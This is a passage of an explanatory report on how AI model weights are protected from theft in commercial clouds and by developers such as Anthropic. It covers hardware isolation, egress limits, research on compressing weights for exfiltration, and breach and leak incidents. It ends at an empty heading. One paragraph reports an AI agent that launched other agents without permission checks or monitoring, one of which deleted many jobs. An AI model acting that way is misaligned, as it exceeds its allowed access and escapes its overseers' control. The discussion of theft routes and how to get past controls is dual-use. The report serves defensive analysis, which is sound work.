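Neither of the two most relevant bills proposed in Congress, as introduced, would require certified hosting for model weights. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in the House in June 2025, would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft, which developers would not have to follow. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing. The department could demand the weights, and the government would then hold another copy that needed protection.

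## How do Amazon, Google and Microsoft protect weights in their commercial clouds?

No law dictates where developers must keep their weights, so the weights' security depends largely on how Amazon, Google and Microsoft build and run their ordinary data centres. The three companies protect weights mostly with the same measures they use for any customer's files and programs. An attacker who entered physically would have to get past the building's security, then the server's firmware, the software that separates tenants, the network, the file encryption and the administrator account controls. Most attackers would come in over the internet, and one who had taken over an account with the right access could bypass nearly all the other defences.

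### The building

According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, AWS restricts entry at the perimeter of its data centres and again at the building, and monitors its infrastructure around the clock. Google adds biometric checks, and Microsoft requires visitors to apply in advance and give a business reason. In the commercial regions with a FedRAMP certificate, assessors have also checked the entrances, visitor records and alarms.

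A thief inside a data center would gain little from an encrypted drive, which might also hold only part of a model. A running server is a better target because it has usable weights in memory. AWS always encrypts the main memory of its newer servers, starting with those built on its own Graviton2 chips, AMD's Milan processors and Intel's Ice Lake processors. Someone who stole a memory module from one of these servers would get encrypted data.

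### Firmware and start-up checks

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a machine and controls its parts. An attacker who alters it operates at a lower level than every other defence, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the change. Amazon, Google and Microsoft therefore fit their servers with a separate security chip, called a hardware root of trust, that checks the firmware.

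Google installs a low-power microcontroller called Titan on servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). Titan identifies each machine and measures its firmware by computing a fingerprint of the code. Each machine also has credentials, the secrets it uses to prove its identity to the rest of Google's systems. Google Cloud encrypts each credential with a key that the machine's root of trust controls, and attaches a policy that the machine must satisfy before it can use the credential. If the policy requires approved firmware, a server with altered firmware can't unlock its credential to prove its identity.

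Amazon's equivalent is the Nitro Security Chip. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an Amazon vice president, describes it as a defence against both unauthorised firmware changes and physical attacks. Microsoft's design is called Project Cerberus. These chips detect firmware that the company has not approved, but they offer much less protection against flaws in approved firmware.

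### The layer between tenants

A cloud server often runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, the program that creates them, has to stop one customer's machine from reading another's memory. If it failed, an attacker could rent a machine on the same server as a developer's and try to read the model weights.

AWS launched its Nitro System in 2017 to make the hypervisor smaller. Separate cards handle storage and networking, so the hypervisor has fewer jobs and less code that could contain a flaw. In June 2026, AWS went further by moving the enforcement of isolation into one small component, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The rest of the hypervisor can't access a customer's memory directly and has to use this component's limited set of commands.

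AWS then used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code behaves as specified in every possible case. The computer-checked proof is 330,000 lines long, by Wilson's count. It shows that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data through the verified commands, and that the code is free of common memory errors.

The proof is strong evidence, but only about the commands for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly, so it does not rule out a processor flaw that leaks data between programs. When AWS released the component, it was available only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

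Google separates some functions physically. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes one custom motherboard that holds the main processors and the Titan chip, and another that holds the chips that take over networking and storage work. Microsoft's Azure also relies on a hypervisor. Microsoft wrote in March 2025 that Azure services do not assume that software running on Azure is safe, in response to a worry that a malicious model might break out of its virtual machine. The isolation that contains such a model also keeps other tenants away from the weights inside the virtual machine.

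Developers of large models probably depend less than most tenants do on the layer that isolates tenants on a shared server. A large model usually uses every accelerator in a server, and a developer that rents the whole server doesn't share it with other tenants.

### The network

Nitro's own components never start an outgoing connection during normal operation, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. They wait for commands, validate them and return results. This makes it harder for a tampered component to send data to an outside server, and an attempt would stand out.

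The rule doesn't apply to the customer's virtual machine, which is where an intruder would more likely be. On AWS and Google Cloud, the default firewall rules for a new virtual machine let all outgoing traffic through. The machine also needs a route to the internet, and the customer decides whether to provide one. If it does, the thief's time is short. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 2-terabyte model from earlier takes

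$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 1{,}600\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 27 minutes, and a 200-gigabyte version takes under three. The cloud companies supply the tools to cap or block this traffic, but the customer has to set the limits.

Google Cloud's *Google Infrastructure Security Design Overview* (2024) describes how Google, besides keeping outsiders off its network, gives each service an identity, controls which services may call one another, and encrypts traffic between workloads. An intruder on one Google machine would still need the right identity to request a file from the storage service.

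### Stored files and their keys

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all encrypt stored files by default. The storage service encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in a key-management service. When a program opens the file, the key-management service checks that the program's account has permission before decrypting the data key.

By default the cloud company manages the master key. A customer can control it instead, deciding which accounts may use it, seeing when they do and disabling it in an emergency. This control is limited when the cloud company has to run the model. AWS encrypts custom models on Bedrock, such as those a customer has fine-tuned, with its own keys unless the customer specifies one. If the customer does, Bedrock creates a "grant" that lets it use that key, which it needs to load the model.

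AWS and Google also let customers keep the master key in hardware outside the cloud, so a customer can cut off the cloud company's access to stored files without its cooperation. But weights that a server has already decrypted stay in its memory until somebody stops the machine, and keeping them hidden there requires confidential computing.

### The cloud company's administrators

AWS's strongest claim is that no system or person, including its own staff, can log in to the host machines in the Nitro System, read the memory of customers' virtual machines or read data on their encrypted drives. Maintenance staff can only use a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data, and AWS logs each use. Because of this design, engineers can't inspect the affected machine when a rare fault appears, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test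 hardware. Wilson adds that AWS has written the limits on operator access into its service terms, so they are also a contractual promise.

Microsoft engineers sometimes need to see customer data when they handle Azure support requests. The engineer asks for temporary access, and an automated system checks the scope of the request, the engineer's permissions and whether the engineer used multi-factor login. A manager may also have to approve. If the engineer needs direct access to customer data, Microsoft asks the customer for approval through a feature called Customer Lockbox, and the engineer waits for an answer. But customers have to turn Lockbox on, and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that Microsoft acknowledges it can bypass the feature in some emergencies and legal cases.

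AWS's Nitro claim covers the machines that run customers' programs and the drives attached to them, while Microsoft's Lockbox covers support work across many Azure services, so the two aren't directly comparable, even though AWS's promise looks much stronger. AWS also has services in which some staff can reach systems that hold customer data. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS gives each operator of those services the minimum access needed for a task, only for as long as necessary, and records and audits what the operator does.

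Google offers confidential computing to isolate workloads from its own administrators, and it divides its supporting services by region so that an administrator with access in one region can't easily gain it in others. Google Cloud customers can also require Google to get their approval before its staff view their data, but like Azure customers, they have to enable this.

### The customer's administrators

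None of these controls stops an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account, because the cloud treats the attacker as the developer.

AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes a partial remedy for customers. A developer can build a machine image (the complete set of software that a virtual machine starts from) that nobody can log in to, including the developer's own staff. Since September 2025, the developer has also been able to check that a running machine uses that image (AWS, 2025). The check relies on attestation, in which the machine produces a signed report of its software and settings. The developer can set its key service to release the key that decrypts the weights only if the report matches the approved image.

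With this in place, an intruder can't simply start an ordinary machine and ask it to decrypt the weights. The intruder would have to change the approved image or the rule for releasing the key, so both need protection too. It also takes a lot of engineering work to run a large model on machines that nobody can log in to when something breaks.

### Whether AI chips get the same isolation

AWS says the Nitro design also protects its AI servers, including those with its Trainium and Inferentia chips and GPU servers such as the P4, P5, G5 and G6 types, so its staff should have no way into those machines either. Amazon's principles for AI infrastructure include model weights among the data that the operator must be unable to access.

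Some newer AWS protections cover less of the hardware that runs AI models. The formally verified component runs on Graviton5 servers, while the P4 and P5 machines use Intel or AMD processors. AWS's list of hardware with always-on memory encryption covers ordinary processors and their main memory, but a running model's weights sit mainly in the accelerator's own memory.

The links between chips matter more for AI than for most other work because, in some training methods, accelerators constantly send one another pieces of the weights. If this traffic were unprotected, a spy with physical access might learn more by tapping a cable than by stealing a drive. Amazon's principles require protection for this traffic as well.

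Microsoft's 2025 account is more general. It describes a model as software running in an Azure virtual machine. This implies that a GPU server gets Azure's usual separation between tenants, but the account includes no separate commitment about the accelerators.

### What outsiders have reviewed

AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's architecture. According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), the review focused on specific claims AWS made about the security of the Nitro APIs, the commands its operators use to manage the machines. The reviewers also looked at how AWS develops and deploys the software behind the APIs. AWS reported that they found no gaps in the design that would undermine its claims. NCC Group wrote that AWS had chosen a design in which a malicious compromise would do about as much harm as a small hardware failure, which suggests that a compromise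 is more likely to cause an outage than a leak.

NCC Group's review is useful evidence that AWS staff can't log in, because outside specialists specifically examined that claim. But it was a design review, so it can't rule out mistakes in the code or in later versions. It also predates Amazon's current system for running models on Bedrock. Wilson's slides slightly overstate the result by crediting NCC Group with affirming "all Nitro System security claims".

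The newer proof has had less outside scrutiny. Saidi wrote in June that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. A computer can check that each step of a proof follows, but people have to judge whether the specification describes the right kind of isolation and whether the assumptions are reasonable.

Auditors also regularly examine all three companies under standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and laboratories test their key-storage hardware under FIPS 140. These checks are broader than NCC Group's, but they are better evidence that a company follows its procedures than that its hypervisor would stop a skilled attacker.

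### Which protections a customer must switch on

A developer who rents a machine gets a good deal of protection by default, but many of the controls that matter most for weights are optional.

| Protection | By default | What the customer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and start-up checks | On | Its own checks on the software it installs |
| Separation from other tenants | On | A dedicated machine with no other tenants |
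| Encryption of stored files | On, with the cloud company's keys | Its own keys and rules for who may use them |
| Control of outgoing traffic | Open firewall rules on AWS and Google Cloud | Firewall rules, speed limits and monitoring |
| Control of copying between accounts | Depends on the permissions the customer grants | Storage policies that accept only approved accounts and networks |
| Locking out its own administrators | Off | A locked-down image, attestation and a matching key rule |
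| Customer approval of support access | Off on Azure and Google Cloud | Customer Lockbox on Azure, or Google's equivalent |

Some defaults have improved. Since 2023 AWS has blocked public access to new storage buckets unless the customer changes the setting, which makes an accident like the exposed Pegasus Airlines data less likely. But a cloud provider can't safely choose the strictest setting for everyone. Most customers want their servers to reach the internet and their engineers to log in, and the provider has no general way to know that one file is worth more than all the others.

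### How managed services keep the weights from customers

In a managed model service, an intruder with full control of a customer's account can't download the model, because the account has no permission to read it and no machine that holds it. The intruder can still run up bills, read the customer's data or try to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Developers who supply models to Bedrock also can't inspect or manage the copy of the weights that AWS runs. AWS sets up a separate deployment account for each developer's models, and developers can't access these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Poolside, which offers its models through Bedrock, confirms that they are encrypted in storage inside such an account.

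Mantle, the newer engine behind Bedrock, extends the Nitro approach to this copy. Mantle has no tools that would let an operator log in, and it accepts only signed software updates. The parts that handle weights must also produce attestation reports. AWS uses the same design in its government region, according to its *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, so customers don't have to move to GovCloud to get this protection.

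Google's platform was called Vertex AI until 22 April 2026, when it became part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It too offers other companies' models as a service on Google Cloud's infrastructure. "Claude on Google Cloud" can now mean either a product that Google Cloud manages or one that Anthropic manages, which uses Google accounts and billing.

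AWS similarly has two Claude products. AWS runs Claude in Bedrock, while Anthropic runs the product described in its *Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic's product runs on AWS infrastructure, but Anthropic may process requests elsewhere for customers who set up their workspaces before 18 September 2026.

At Microsoft, who operates a model depends on its developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in Foundry itself, and in 2025 it wrote that model developers, including OpenAI, had no access to the models it hosted. Claude was added later, and Anthropic operates it even when it runs on Azure hardware, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that customers can also choose an Anthropic-hosted version, which may process data outside Azure.

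| Product | Who operates the model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, with some exceptions for older workspaces |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google Cloud |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic-managed systems |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Azure |
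| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Possibly outside Azure |

Customers care about who operates a model mostly because of their own data. InfoQ (2026) found that European companies had an easier time approving OpenAI's models on Azure than Claude, because Microsoft handles the data itself. The operator's security rules also cover the weights. Anthropic can apply its own rules to models it operates, such as requiring a second employee to approve access, but it has to rely on AWS's rules when AWS is the operator. The weights then depend on the security of both companies.

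The developer also can't see how people use its model. Anthropic requires human review of prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, but AWS does the reviewing. AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and doesn't share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If someone used Bedrock to copy a model's abilities from its answers, AWS would be better placed than Anthropic to notice.

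### What the companies don't disclose

None of the three companies appears to publish how many employees can reach machines that process weights. AWS says nobody can log in to Nitro or Mantle machines. But people still write, approve and sign the software on those machines, and a malicious update could do things that an operator can't. AWS doesn't say how many people can approve a change to Mantle, or how many of them would have to cooperate to get a harmful one through.

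AWS's promises about Mantle are also more precise for prompts than for weights. AWS says no operator can access customer data "such as inference prompts or completions", but weights belong to the model's developer, not to the customer in that sentence. The ban on logging in should protect weights in a running machine's memory, but AWS doesn't say who can read the stored copy in the deployment account. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but gives no technical details.

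AWS's description of Mantle also doesn't cover how a developer delivers its weights, who holds the keys during the transfer, how many copies AWS makes, or whether AWS limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some secrecy is reasonable, since these details could help attackers, and a developer as large as Anthropic can presumably get answers in private. Outsiders can't tell what answers it got, or whether a smaller developer would get the same ones.

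## What do AI developers add to the cloud's own protection?

The cloud treats a thief who has taken over an engineer's account as the developer. The developer therefore has to guard against such thieves itself, by deciding who may request the weights, which laptops they may use and how fast data can leave. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed list of the controls it uses.

### Anthropic's ten controls

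Anthropic first applied its stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The main worry was that a thief could use the model, without its safeguards, to help make biological or similar weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company added more than 100 security controls. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable ones.

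| Control | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Moving terabytes out quickly or without anyone noticing |
| Approval by a second employee | Reaching the weights through one stolen or misused account |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Running malware on an employee's laptop |
| Hardware security keys | Stealing a login through a fake web page |
| Only approved devices | Logging in to systems that hold weights from an outsider's computer |
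| Storage restrictions | Copying weights into storage outside Anthropic's perimeter |
| Hourly re-authentication | Using a stolen privileged session for long |
| Network segmentation | Moving from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Doing unusual things on several systems without raising an alert |
| Network source policies | Using stolen credentials from outside approved locations |

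Together, these controls limit what a thief can do with the stolen credentials of an engineer who has a privileged cloud account. The network source policy rejects sensitive requests from the thief's own computer, so the thief has to work from an approved location, perhaps through the engineer's laptop. The software rule makes this harder, although Anthropic credits it only with stopping "less sophisticated malware". The cloud session also expires within an hour, and renewing it requires a physical key that works only with Anthropic's real login page.

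The thief still has no access to the weights. An employee who wants access must use the key again, give a reason and have a second person approve the request, and the permission Anthropic grants expires after a limited time. A thief who got past these checks would probably want to copy the files straight into another storage account. That copy could travel over the cloud company's fast internal network, where a cap on internet traffic might not apply, so the storage restriction matters as much as the cap.

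Most of these controls are settings that somebody at Anthropic can change. An attacker who could edit the list of approved networks or storage accounts could get around the rules that use it. Anthropic therefore requires a cryptographic signature on each change to its security code, extra reviews for some changes and a named team for the most important parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes. A policy page from Anthropic (2026) also records a 2024 plan to plant fake model weights as traps, since no honest employee would have a reason to open them.

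### Whom the controls are meant to stop

The aim of ASL-3 is to protect weights against "most attackers", including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes three groups:

- state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with new chains of attacks or by compromising an employee;
- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can develop attacks using flaws nobody has yet reported;
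- sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

The last exclusion is broader than it sounds, because an ordinary researcher who may ask for an hour's access counts as "sophisticated". Until 14 May 2025 the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion that day, in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Second-person approval should still hinder a dishonest researcher, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls as a whole would stop one. (Critics and the company have also disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff fall under this exclusion.)

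Despite the similar names, ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, which covers disgruntled employees as well as criminal groups.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation for leaving out the strongest attackers. The 2025 standard excluded them because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second explanation is more worrying. A state that gains little from a model may not bother to steal it, but the models have become much more useful since 2025.

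Outsiders can check only part of this. Auditors have certified Anthropic under general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and the company hires specialists to attack its systems. An early outside audit of the ASL-3 design produced suggestions that Anthropic called important but didn't publish. Anthropic also withheld an appendix of the February report and part of the note on second-person approval, citing public safety for both. In April, it repeated the ten controls in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview and again withheld part of that note, this time citing protection of intellectual property.

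### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in mid-August, covering events up to 15 July. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the section on weights (6.4) lists the same ten controls and excludes the same kinds of attacker. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack chains. It also withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limit is one of them.

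The models protected by those controls had improved a great deal since Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions when the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad". Anthropic's list of controls kept the same ten headings. Anthropic could have strengthened security under them, by lowering its egress limits or closing exceptions, but it didn't claim to stop any new class of attacker.

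Restricting access to a model also protects its weights less if the developer sells another model with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 was available only by invitation because of its hacking ability, but Anthropic widely sold Claude Fable 5, which had identical weights and more filters, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have had Mythos 5.

According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic expects weight security to get harder for three reasons. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defences, so more attackers can mount sophisticated operations. As Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes its models harder to copy from their answers, theft becomes a more attractive way to get a model without safeguards.

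AI agents inside the company add a risk that the ten controls weren't mainly designed for. In April Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access", which made a leak of sensitive data more likely. The August report says an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that ran without permission checks or automated monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out when they saw that the jobs were missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover every employee or everything on such clusters. Neither the blogger nor Mowshowitz mentions any access to weights in this incident, but it suggests that an agent could do a lot on a sensitive cluster before anyone looked.

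### When the weights are on a partner's machines

Where a cloud company runs the model, as AWS does in Bedrock, Anthropic has to rely on that company's controls. The 2025 report requires such partners to have "equivalent security controls". Its examples include multi-factor login, code review by several people, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone gets access to a model deployment.

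The examples don't mention egress limits. The list isn't exhaustive, and a contract may well set a limit, but Anthropic described this control as unusual and experimental, so a partner is less likely to have it already. Anthropic also hasn't explained publicly how it checks that a partner's controls are equivalent. How it checks matters more with each new provider, given its warning about uneven maturity.

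Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, promises that Anthropic will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone.

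### What other developers have promised

Other large developers made public commitments in 2025, most of them less specific about individual controls. Google DeepMind assigned roughly RAND's SL2 to most dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 to a model that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it treated these levels as recommendations for the whole field. xAI aimed to protect against motivated attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to Anthropic's scope. Microsoft aimed to protect its high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and from insiders. OpenAI required stronger security once a model reached what it calls "High" capability in an area such as biology. Meta made the loosest commitment, promising for its most dangerous category to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

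Amazon mostly relied on AWS's existing protections, including Nitro and its key-management service, which is reasonable for models that stay on AWS. Google and Microsoft can also keep their own models in their own clouds, so they have less need for rules about other companies' clouds. Such rules matter more for a company like OpenAI, which rents from several providers. A developer's promise to stop a certain kind of attacker should apply wherever the weights are, but it doesn't specify which protections a GPU cloud should install.

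These commitments can change quickly. Anthropic's policy alone went through five versions between February and July 2026.

### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit assumes that some thieves will get past everything else and tries to make the last step slow. The shortest possible time to copy a model, in seconds, is

$$t = \frac{8S}{c\,r}$$

where $S$ is the size in bytes, $c$ is the number of times smaller the thief can make the file, and $r$ is the permitted rate in bits per second. For the 2-terabyte model:

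| Permitted rate | No compression | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |

The times assume that the thief can use the whole allowance around the clock. In practice customers use most of it, so a theft would take longer. But $r$ is the total over every exit a thief could use, so ten exits capped at 10 megabits each are no better than one capped at 100.

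Slowing the copy helps only if the defender notices the theft before it finishes. If the defender has a fixed chance $p$ of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing in $T$ days is $(1-p)^T$. With an illustrative 5% daily chance of detection, the thief succeeds 39% of the time when the copy takes 18.5 days. Compressing the weights fourfold raises that to 79%, and compressing them 16-fold raises it to 94%. So when the connection's speed limit is already low, improving detection can help as much as lowering the limit further.

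The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' traffic. If ten million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 5,000 words at six bytes a word, the total is 300 gigabytes a day, an average of 28 megabits per second. A thief who could use one hundredth of this traffic would need almost two years to copy the 2-terabyte model, or six weeks to copy a version 16 times smaller. A service that makes images or video needs a much looser limit, because a single one-megabyte image holds more than 30 times as many bytes as a user's daily text.

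The developer itself also has to move the weights. At 10 megabits per second, sending a new model to one more region would take 18.5 days, so a developer presumably needs a faster route for releases. The egress limit then protects the weights only as well as the developer controls that route.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary. It hoped to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already had a side benefit, because staff had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic has not disclosed the rates, and in February it claimed only that the limits made theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

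### How much smaller a thief could make the file

The compression factor matters as much as the rate. Until recently, most estimates took it from models that companies compress for everyday use, which have to run efficiently while compressed. A thief can accept a file that doesn't work until it is repaired later.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker could compress model weights before stealing them. They replaced groups of weights with the closest matches from a small shared list, which takes much less space, and then briefly retrained the model to recover its abilities. On Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the weights to 1.15 bits each, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6%. The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the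 original training data. A model with randomly chosen weights did no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the retraining alone could not explain the compressed model's accuracy.

The paper reports 16-fold compression. Dividing the usual 16 bits by 1.15 gives about 14-fold, which is still more than three times the compression of four-bit rounding.

Their result on a larger model, Qwen2-7B, is less impressive. At 1.52 bits per weight it scored 48.5 on MMLU, against 34 for a leading conventional method. But the original model scores about 70, so this copy had lost much of its ability. They gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, and more might have helped.

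The paper's highest compression figures, around 100-fold or more, need more caution. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B kept very low error at 0.1 bits per weight, which would make it 160 times smaller. That error measures how far the compressed weights are from the originals, not how well a repaired model answers questions. They say only that such compression may be possible. If larger models compress better, as their comparisons suggest, the leading models would be the easiest to shrink. For now, 14- to 16-fold is a reasonable figure for planning, though it is based on a small model.

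Brown and colleagues estimated how much compressing the weights would speed up their theft from a service roughly like GPT-4. They assumed that the thief already controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't physically remove a drive. They also assumed that the defender inspects outgoing traffic and limits its capacity to suit normal use, that the thief can use only a fraction of that traffic, and that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. Under these assumptions, compression cuts the time needed to steal the weights from months to days.

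The assumption about partial copies favours the defender, and RAND assumed the opposite when it warned that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. The assumption that attackers can repair the model favours the attacker, because repair means training the model, which takes more memory and skill than running it. A criminal gang might struggle to repair a trillion-parameter model that a rival company or a state could repair.

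### Watching what leaves, and marking what is stolen

Brown and colleagues also studied three defences. A developer can alter the weights so that they compress badly. It can keep changing them in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. Or it can put a hidden watermark in the weights that identifies them later. Brown and colleagues prefer the watermark, which needed few resources and was reasonably robust. A watermark helps to prove a theft rather than prevent one, and only if the developer can get hold of the suspected copy, which may never happen if the thief uses the model in secret.

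Rinberg and colleagues proposed another defence in November 2025, which checks the model's answers for hidden data. A language model should give nearly the same answer each time from the same prompt and the same random choices, so a separate, trusted machine can rerun a sample of requests and compare its answers with those the main server sent out. If an intruder has been using the answers to carry other data, they won't match. Answers from uncompromised servers also differ slightly, because chips round their arithmetic in different ways, so the researchers had to measure how much variation is normal.

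Tests of the method used open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, it cut the data a thief could extract to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. A theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long. Even if the thief compressed the weights 16-fold, it would take over 12 times as long as stealing uncompressed weights with no checks in place.

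This works only if the intruder doesn't control the machine that does the checking, which is hard to ensure if the same administrators manage both that machine and the servers it checks. The method also covers only weights on the servers that answer prompts, not weights in a training cluster or in storage, where an intruder doesn't need to send anything through the model's answers.

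## Have weights been stolen from a cloud, and what do the nearest incidents show?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights from a cloud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights up to December 2025. The nearest case since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for other businesses. The attackers reached some incomplete weights, but it isn't clear that they copied them.

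### The Fireworks AI breaches

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. In its first bulletin, Fireworks wrote that the intruder had reached stored secrets such as access keys, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or training data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks revised this on 9 November, saying that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts.

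Fireworks said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The attacker may have downloaded these or only been able to open them. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that the criminals stole "AI-specific data", but doesn't say whether this included the weights. The "incomplete models" could be checkpoints from unfinished training or fragments of finished models.

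If the attacker did copy the weights, this was a theft from a commercial cloud, but probably a minor one. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose original weights anyone can download. A thief would mostly gain whatever customers had added through their own training.

Fireworks suffered another breach on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The attacker ran a workload on those machines and reached more customer data. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the earlier breach. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin, reports that Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

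### Why a theft might stay secret

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice a theft. A developer that does notice may have little reason to announce it. California's reporting rule, for example, might not apply to a theft that injured nobody.

An intruder breached OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not disclose it publicly, and the press reported it a year later. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder took details of how OpenAI designs its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder is not thought to have reached algorithms or training data, and there is no report that weights were stolen.

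Victims can also be wrong about what they lost, as Fireworks was for a month.

The lack of public cases may prove little, because thefts can stay secret. If each theft has a chance $q$ of becoming public, the chance that $n$ thefts all stay secret is $(1-q)^n$. Five thefts would all stay secret 59% of the time if $q$ is 10%, but only 3% of the time if $q$ is 50%. Nobody knows the real value of $q$, but it surely depends on the thief. A criminal gang would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom, and a hobbyist might post it online, so the lack of public cases is fair evidence that such people haven't stolen a leading model. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, which would want to use a stolen model quietly.

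### Leaks by people who were given the weights

Some closed weights have become public without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta tried to get copies taken down, but they kept circulating.

In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online in the same way. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older model.

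In both cases the weights leaked, and the developer permanently lost control of them. The leaks came from people or organisations that had permission to hold the files, so stronger isolation or encryption in the developer's cloud would not have stopped them. A managed model service does prevent this kind of leak, because customers never receive the weights.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of GPU clouds

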